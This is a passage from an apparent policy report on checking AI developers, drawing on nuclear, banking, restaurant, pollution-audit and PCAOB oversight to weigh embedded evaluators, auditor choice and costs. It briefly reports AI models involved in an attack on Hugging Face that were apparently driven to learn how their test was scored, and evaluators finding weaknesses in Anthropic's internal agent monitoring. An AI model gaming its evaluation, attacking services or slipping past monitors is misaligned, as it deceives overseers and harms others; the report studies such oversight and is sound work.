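The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, as Charnock and colleagues note. A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, requires the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access a regular employee has. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless she asks them to, which prohibits warnings like those the guards radioed at Upper Big Branch.

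A resident inspector typically starts the day by reading the control room's logs from the night before. She sits in on the morning meeting, looks through the problems that staff have reported, and walks around part of the plant. If something looks wrong, she can call in specialists. She can't normally shut the reactor down herself, but the commission can order a shutdown. The commission also moves residents to another site after at most seven years.

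The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest American banks, those with assets above $500 billion. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

Slaughterhouse inspectors have the most immediate power. A plant cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. Inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, and can stop the line if they find a problem. A slaughterhouse that keeps its inspector waiting loses production time, whereas most other companies benefit from delaying an inspector.

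### When inspectors get used to a place

The main danger of keeping an inspector at one site is that she stops noticing its problems. The best measurements of this come from Florida restaurants, where Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced inspections from 2004 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 that returning inspectors reported. The number jumped whenever a new inspector arrived, fell sharply on her second visit and then changed little until someone replaced her.

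Jin and Lee give two reasons. First, restaurants learn what their inspector cares about. If she is strict about bathrooms but relaxed about food temperatures, the restaurant cleans its bathrooms and neglects its fridges, and the next inspector finds the warm food. Second, inspectors pay less attention once they know a place. An inspector looks everywhere on her first visit, but later concentrates on the areas where she found problems before.

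To separate these effects, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was about each category of violation. After adjusting for those differences, they found that a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous one would have on a second visit. They attribute about half to two-thirds of the original gap to fading attention.

Corruption is an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount, and a restaurant willing to bribe an inspector would have had reason to do so on her first visit. The agency also wasn't creating the gap by sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants, because the gap remained when Jin and Lee looked at changes of inspector caused by retirements and new hiring in the area, which no single restaurant could influence.

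These inspectors usually visited a restaurant no more than twice a year, so the study can't show how quickly an inspector who was there every day would become worse at noticing faults. In the earlier example, if familiarity halved the resident's daily chance of noticing the fault to 5%, she would still have a 40% chance of finding it within ten days, eight times the visitor's. But if she had come to think of the fault as normal, her chance would be zero however long she stayed.

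Wells Fargo shows how little a permanent presence can achieve when examiners accept what managers tell them. In September 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened up to two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The OCC had examiners on site throughout. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that they had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive plans. When they raised the complaints with a senior executive, the executive replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. The review found no evidence that the examiners then tested the bank's controls in depth.

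The examiners may have become too comfortable with the bank or had too much else to do. Either way, they had access, a specific warning and the legal power to follow it up, but they relied on inquiry, the weakest kind of audit evidence. They would have learned much more by telephoning a random sample of customers with new accounts.

### Rotation and outside review

Rotation addresses both of Jin and Lee's explanations. In their simulation, assigning inspectors at random within each district raised the share of inspections by someone new from 27% to over 80% and increased the number of reported violations by 11% to 18%, depending on the category. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one had an effect at least 12 times as large. Choosing and training good inspectors may therefore matter more than rotating them, although it could also cost far more. A higher count of violations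 also isn't always more accurate.

A new resident also has to learn the site, which could take months at a nuclear plant or an AI developer. An overseer with two residents can replace them one at a time, so that one always knows the site while the other still finds some of it strange.

Where there are too few qualified people to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere periodically review the residents' findings. At Wells Fargo, such a reviewer might have asked what the examiners did about the 700 complaints. The reviewer would need to see the evidence as well as the finished report, because a resident who has stopped noticing a problem won't write about it.

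### Two short stays at AI developers

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside an AI developer with access like an employee's. METR carried out the earliest one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones. According to METR, an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise.

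METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for working on site, since an outsider testing the public product would probably have missed the flaw. But there was only one reviewer, who examined only some of the monitoring. METR's published account doesn't mention a test of whether staff dealt properly with alerts, and the systems have probably changed since.

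METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The original plan was for two days, but the company agreed to further visits. The evaluators concluded that one of the models' main motivations was to find out how their test was scored. They could not query the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity.

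Both stays were closer to long visits than to resident inspection. The evaluators at OpenAI also arrived after the harm and had to reconstruct events from records that a resident inspector could have started checking months earlier.

### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

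Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's conclusions.

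The team published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But the team thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR had reviewed another section of the same Risk Report under older terms, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show what the extra access achieved. But under the new terms, readers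 no longer have to wonder whether Anthropic has suppressed an unfavourable review.

Readers still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is reasonable, and METR lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the removed evidence instead of Anthropic's.

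OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

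NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme is more restrictive. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

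### Choosing the terms

"Employee-like access" can describe very different arrangements, because access varies widely among employees. Charnock and colleagues set out the choices a developer and an evaluator have to make. The table compares their recommendations with the terms of the two pilots that sent six people each.

| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
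|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, and model alignment | So far, how much AI speeds up AI research and the risks of that | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months |
| Information | The same access as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Employee-like access | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and talks with researchers |
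| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports |
| Redaction | Narrow grounds, agreed in advance | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose whether redactions matter | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Charnock and colleagues chose the three areas in their recommended scope because outsiders can hardly examine them without this kind of access. They would add others later, such as the protection of model weights. A narrow scope makes a pilot easier to start, but the developer may steer the evaluator away from its worst problems. The evaluator should therefore have the right to ask for access beyond the scope when she finds something unexpected.

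A fixed stay is easier to plan, but it can end before the evaluator understands the systems, as nearly happened at OpenAI. In a flexible stay, the evaluator remains until she has answered agreed questions, which can lead to arguments about when she has finished. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often. They would accept periodic reviews where there are too few evaluators, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Spot checks could fill some of the gaps.

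They recommend that evaluators gather information by combining direct access to systems, conversations with staff and internal documents, because each can expose omissions in the others. An evaluator might read in a policy that staff review serious alerts within an hour, hear from an engineer that they rarely manage it at weekends, and then measure the delays in the alert system.

Apollo's terms would make such a finding harder to report. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters more for things that no system records, such as a researcher's belief that a safety technique is about to stop working, than for things a log can prove. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards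 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement.

A developer could also insist on an exit clause that lets it block publication of the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues think this might persuade more companies to take part. But a lack of published findings would then be hard to interpret, and an announcement that evaluators had been on site could reassure people who should be worried.

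Compared with other resident inspectors, AI evaluators are weakest at escalating problems that a company doesn't fix. METR's public account of the March pilot describes no formal procedure for responding if Anthropic had refused to fix the weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a named senior employee accountable for responding to problems. Serious or unresolved ones would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government agency if the company still did nothing. Even under this proposal, the evaluator would have no power comparable to a slaughterhouse inspector's authority to stop the production line.

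Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Placing evaluators on site without giving them any influence would be a new form of paper compliance.

A resident can already check whether monitoring covers the agents it is supposed to cover. Apollo's pilot also starts from claims specific enough to be refuted, for example that models have not tried to undermine human control during internal use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature, because they make few structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and the science of measuring loss of control is immature. She is right about broad claims such as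 "this model is safe".

### Secrets and legal exposure

Developers worry that resident evaluators will learn too much. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model or pick up engineers' unwritten methods for solving a problem, and she will still know what she learned after she leaves.

Other industries have dealt with similar worries. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices inside the banks they examine and can read the relevant systems but not change them. AI developers could seat evaluators away from unrelated projects, issue them company laptops, log what they open and screen any notes they take away. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar wait before evaluators could join a competitor would reduce the risk from what they remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strong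 enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

These protections can defeat their purpose if the developer controls too much. An escort who sits beside the evaluator all day will hear her questions and may discourage staff from answering. Logging her access afterward would protect most secrets and give managers less warning of where she is looking.

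A developer that invites evaluators in may create evidence against itself, because their findings could end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. The developer's agreement with evaluators can require them to warn it of any legal demand for their records, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The agreement can also protect evaluators from being sued for testing in good faith within the agreed limits, so that they don't soften their conclusions out of fear.

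No contract can remove this risk entirely. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear it, because an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging would provide no assurance. They also raise a more troubling problem, which is that voluntary assessments expose only the companies that agree to them. A legal duty on every frontier developer to host evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing.

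## Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

A law requiring every frontier developer to host evaluators would still have to specify who chooses them. That choice matters because a lenient auditor can undermine any of the methods described so far. She can hint at the date of an unannounced visit, re-run only the easy tests, accept whatever log extracts the company sends, and interview the people a manager suggests. Her report would list the same methods as a strict auditor's, and few readers could tell the two reports apart.

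### How a market for leniency forms

In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays her and can replace her. The invented numbers below illustrate how this affects her incentives.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $30,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep it as a client for five more years, for a total of $150,000. She then finds a serious violation. If there is a 50% chance that the factory will switch auditors because she reports it, reporting it costs her $75,000 on average. A false clean report could cost her the licence to audit, which is worth $1 million to her, but if the chance that anyone finds out is only 1%, the expected loss is $10,000. An auditor who cares only about money will therefore leave the violation out of her report.

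Two changes could reverse this. If someone other than the factory assigns the auditors, the factory can't drop her, so honesty costs her nothing. If the regulator repeats a random fifth of her measurements, and is sure to catch the lie when it repeats the false one, the expected cost of lying rises to $200,000.

Most auditors care about more than money, but a few who don't can make audits unreliable if firms choose their own auditors. Suppose nine out of ten auditors catch 60% of hollow firms and the tenth catches 10%. If auditors were assigned at random, the average catch rate would be 55%. If hollow firms could choose, they would all go to the tenth auditor, and the catch rate would fall to 10%, too low for a clean report to mean much. The other nine auditors would lose clients, and some might relax their standards to win them back.

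Competition can therefore make auditing worse. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, which summarises a review of the research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, lists competition among the conditions that make outside monitors more lenient. Monitors are also more lenient when the monitored firm pays them directly, has worked with them for a long time or could buy other services from them, and when they have less training.

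A middleman could even find a lenient auditor for a company. The anonymous whistleblower in effect accused the compliance start-up Delve of doing this when it sent customers to particular audit firms, though Delve denies the accusation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to break up such a market comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed qualified scientists and had to renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

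*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered audit results unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but visiting a typical plant three times, taking all the samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

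The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the audit for those plants in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
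3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Such a repeat, made to test the auditor and not the plant, is called a backcheck.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

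The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of smoke and dust that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings of smoke and dust that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

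("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for smoke and dust, while backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the backchecks found.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new one. Each firm used the same staff and equipment under both, so the difference probably came from the incentives rather than from honest auditors being more willing to join the new system.

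The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a reason to worry. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also enlarged the average difference. It fell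 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients without random assignment. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began. This is weaker evidence that the pay had an effect of its own, because something else could have changed at the same time.

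The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. The researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300, but warn that this estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warn that the results could fade after two years, for example if the people doing backchecks started colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator later required auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research centre that helped run the study, says both were among the measures the experiment tested. If factories still pay their auditors directly, the effect could be smaller than in the experiment, because side payments would be easier to arrange.

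India's national government issued its own rules in August 2025, which also assign auditors at random. But according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a government official's findings normally prevail if they conflict with an auditor's. The piece objects that this makes private audits merely advisory, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. Both objections matter because random assignment protects an auditor from the factory, but doesn't stop an official from disregarding her findings.

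### Who pays factory auditors

Auditors of working conditions also find fewer violations when the factory pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

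When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand buying the goods paid (5.9 rather than 6.5). The brands nearly always decided who would pay and which factories to have audited, so the 8% mostly reflects the effect of payment, without the added effect of factories shopping around for an auditor. This may be one reason it is so much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat.

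Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, a pattern also seen when the same inspectors returned to restaurants in Florida. The team's make-up mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, perhaps because most of the workers were women, and auditors said women were more open with other women. Teams with more in-house training also reported more violations. A longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate, but most of the known faults of factory audits involve missed problems.

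Independence alone doesn't make an auditor good. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent outside auditors. The brand's auditors were also independent of the factories, and their employer stood to lose if they missed something. An outside auditing company with many clients may lose very little from one bad audit. An overseer should therefore ask who pays an auditor and what the auditor stands to lose by being wrong.

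### Inspecting the audit firms

American public companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has set auditing standards and inspected the auditors' work. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's finished audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the audit opinion. The PCAOB lists the most serious deficiencies in Part I.A of a published report on the firm.

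The share of audits with such deficiencies at the four largest firms has changed a great deal. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) gives the figures up to 2024, and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the latest.

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
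|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 the rate was 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. It was far higher at the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

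A deficiency means that the auditor didn't do enough to know whether the company's accounts were right. The accounts weren't necessarily wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. IFAC, the international federation of accountants, points out that inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so these deficiency rates don't describe a firm's average work. The samples are also small. The PCAOB (2026) found serious deficiencies in eight of the 64 KPMG audits it reviewed and three of 64 at Deloitte, a gap that chance could explain.

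EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three in a single year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, so either EY's audits got much better or the inspections got easier.

PCAOB staff reported in October 2026 that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been about 17% if the previous trend had continued. It questions the much larger reported fall, partly because the PCAOB has not explained what the firms did differently.

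The overseer has been under pressure, with a change of leadership and a smaller budget, as Ellis (2026) reports. It brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and the penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton are some evidence that inspectors have not become lenient with every firm, but they don't rule out more lenient treatment of the largest firms. A backcheck of the overseer could test for this by having a second team re-inspect a random sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's conclusions.

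An audit firm can also cheat its overseer, as KPMG did. In 2015, after poor inspection results, the firm hired an employee of the PCAOB, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Someone still at the board leaked later lists. KPMG staff reviewed the chosen audits and revised some working papers before the inspectors saw them. The scheme came to light in 2017, after someone inside the firm reported it. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over the scheme and over cheating by staff on internal training exams.

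KPMG learned from the leak which audits would be inspected, much as miners at Upper Big Branch learned from the guards' radio calls that inspectors were coming. KPMG's staff were professional auditors who knew why an inspector needs a fair sample, but some of them cheated when their own results were at stake.

### Who chooses an AI developer's auditor

Under the White House accord, AI developers choose their own outside auditors, which they are due to hire by the end of December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do these assessments, what counts as independence, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether those controls work. Desai's description of the gap is fair, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments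 and would probably gain business from stricter requirements for assessors.

She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. These would help, but similar safeguards failed in Gujarat's old system because the factories chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the audits.

Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that stopping an auditor's fee from depending on her findings isn't enough, since she may still want to be hired again. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The accord's signatories are to hire auditors under the old arrangement by the same deadline. The paper discusses several alternatives but doesn't choose one, because there is little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat.

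| Arrangement | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | It is quick and needs no new law | The auditor can lose the client by reporting bad news |
| All developers pay into a fund, which hires the auditors | No developer can withhold its auditor's fee | Developers may gain influence over the fund or keep it too small |
| A regulator assigns the auditor and sets the fee | The developer can't shop for leniency | Politicians can cut the regulator's budget or replace its leaders |
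| Philanthropists pay | The auditor doesn't need the developer's money | The developer can still refuse access |
| An insurer chooses and pays | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers | It has no reason to look for harm that the policy excludes |

Insurers that cover harm from AI would have a reason to hire careful auditors because, like the clothing brand, they would pay for their auditors' mistakes. But some insurers have begun to exclude such harm from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI systems. An insurer whose policy excludes a catastrophe, or caps the payout far below the damage, has little reason to pay for a thorough audit of that risk.

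An evaluator funded by philanthropy takes no fee from the developer but still needs its permission to see the next model. METR has admitted that it felt this pressure in its report on four developers. Because the developer can withdraw access after an unfavourable report, the evaluator has the same kind of reason to be lenient that the fee gave auditors in Gujarat. Donated money is therefore much more useful where the law, or a contract that the developer can't cancel, guarantees access.

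A sensible arrangement would combine parts of the table. Every frontier developer would pay a levy into a common fund. An independent body would choose an auditor at random from qualified candidates with no conflicts of interest, and pay the auditor a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI company. The developer could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a recent job at a competitor, but the body would decide whether the objection was valid, so that the developer couldn't keep objecting until it got the auditor it wanted.

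Until a law requires this, a developer could adopt some of it voluntarily. It could let someone else choose the auditor, pay her for three years in advance, and sign a contract that it can't end because of her findings. It could also publish the fee. If re-running a sample of safety tests takes $200,000 of computing and the whole audit costs $150,000, readers would have reason to ask whether the auditor skipped the tests or the developer supplied the computing.

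### A small pool with many ties

Random assignment works only if there are several auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations specialising in outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including government institutes, probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. If Apollo is still that small, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of its staff.

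The organisations also specialise. Apollo mainly tests for deception, for example, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. If only one organisation can do a particular job, choosing the auditor at random makes no difference, and neither the overseer nor the developer can easily replace a bad one.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That may be too strict, since a financial auditor doesn't need to know how to run a client's factory. But an auditor who doesn't understand how a developer trains its models will have to accept the developer's explanations.

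Many of the people who do understand it own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit leaders hold no shares in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Former employees can have trouble selling, because shares in a private company may have no ready buyers. The paper also suggests waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task for the audit but not lead it.

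In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's income. An AI auditor whose only clients were six equal-paying frontier developers would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15%, and ten to get down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could also take on smaller AI companies. A common fund would avoid the problem because no single developer would be paying the auditor.

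Universities are the most obvious source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students and researchers who already have many of the technical skills, and setting up an accreditation system with specialist qualifications. Some of those researchers will hope to work for a developer later, and a waiting period before they could do so would discourage them from auditing. An overseer may have to pay auditors much more to make up for that.

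### Checking the AI auditors

Backchecks could work at least as well for AI as they did in Gujarat. Suppose an evaluator reports results for 200 safety tests but made up ten of them. A second evaluator who repeats a random 20% of the tests has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the first evaluator made up only one result, the chance is 20%, which may be enough to deter her if being caught would end her career.

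An AI backcheck can also be fairer to the auditor, because a saved copy of a model does not change, while pollution at a factory may change in the ten days between an audit and a backcheck. The second evaluator would still have to allow for random variation in the model's answers, and would need the same access as the first.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy with AI developers. In Gujarat, the auditor's number could be compared with one from a backcheck. An AI evaluator's most important conclusion may be that a company's monitoring would miss a clever model, and nobody can score that by comparing two numbers. A bonus for matching test results could lead evaluators to neglect such questions.

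The people who did the backchecks in Gujarat came from colleges that could not audit those plants themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. AI evaluators mostly know one another and may hope to work together, which makes them poor judges of each other's work. Government institutes might be better placed to check evaluators' work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had more than 100 technical staff in early 2026.

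Brundage and colleagues want a permanent "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay staff more than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. Inspections would sometimes involve having a second auditor repeat the work. To limit the influence of any one government or industry, Brundage and colleagues suggest varied funding sources, a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing, and a role for several governments in appointing it.

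These protections address the kind of pressure that the PCAOB has been under since 2025. They would not have stopped the leak to KPMG, which took only a job offer and a willing insider. In a field of a few hundred people, an overseer would probably recruit from the evaluators it inspects and lose staff to them. Waiting periods would help here too, but the overseer could also avoid keeping a list that someone could leak. It could choose which audits to inspect at random on the morning of each visit, and copy the files before telling the auditor which ones it had chosen, so that nobody could revise them in advance.

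## What checking an AI developer would cost and which methods to buy first

An overseer with limited money and a few hundred qualified evaluators to draw on can't use every method at every AI developer. The auditor's fee is the easiest cost to measure, but it may be the smallest. The developer also gives up staff time, may have to delay its work, and risks having its secrets leak.

### Fees and staff time in other industries

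Larger American public companies must pay an auditor to check their internal controls over financial reporting. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year this requirement first applied to them, and then generally levelled off. GAO warns that its sample of 96 companies doesn't represent all public companies.

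Companies also spend their own staff's time on these controls. GAO's analysis of an older survey suggests that auditors' fees were almost half of the total cost, and staff, software and travel made up the rest. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) puts the average company's yearly budget for this work at $1.6 million and 11,800 hours, or about six people working full time.

Cunningham, a corporate governance specialist who wants Congress to ease the audit requirement, argues that companies now design controls to be easy to audit instead of effective. He cites Center for Audit Quality figures for 2013 to 2022, which show that when companies had to make major corrections to their accounts, only 8% to 26% of their earlier reports on controls had mentioned the relevant problem. Allen (2025), a witness at the same congressional hearing, presented evidence that these audits may reduce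 companies' investment in innovation. By paying for a long list of sign-offs, an AI overseer could likewise encourage developers to design controls that are easy to audit and to invest less in innovation.

Nuclear power costs more to oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the annual fee for an operating reactor at about $5.9 million. The NRC bills inspections separately, at $337 an hour. A typical reactor has received 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). At that rate, direct inspection costs about $680,000 per reactor each year.

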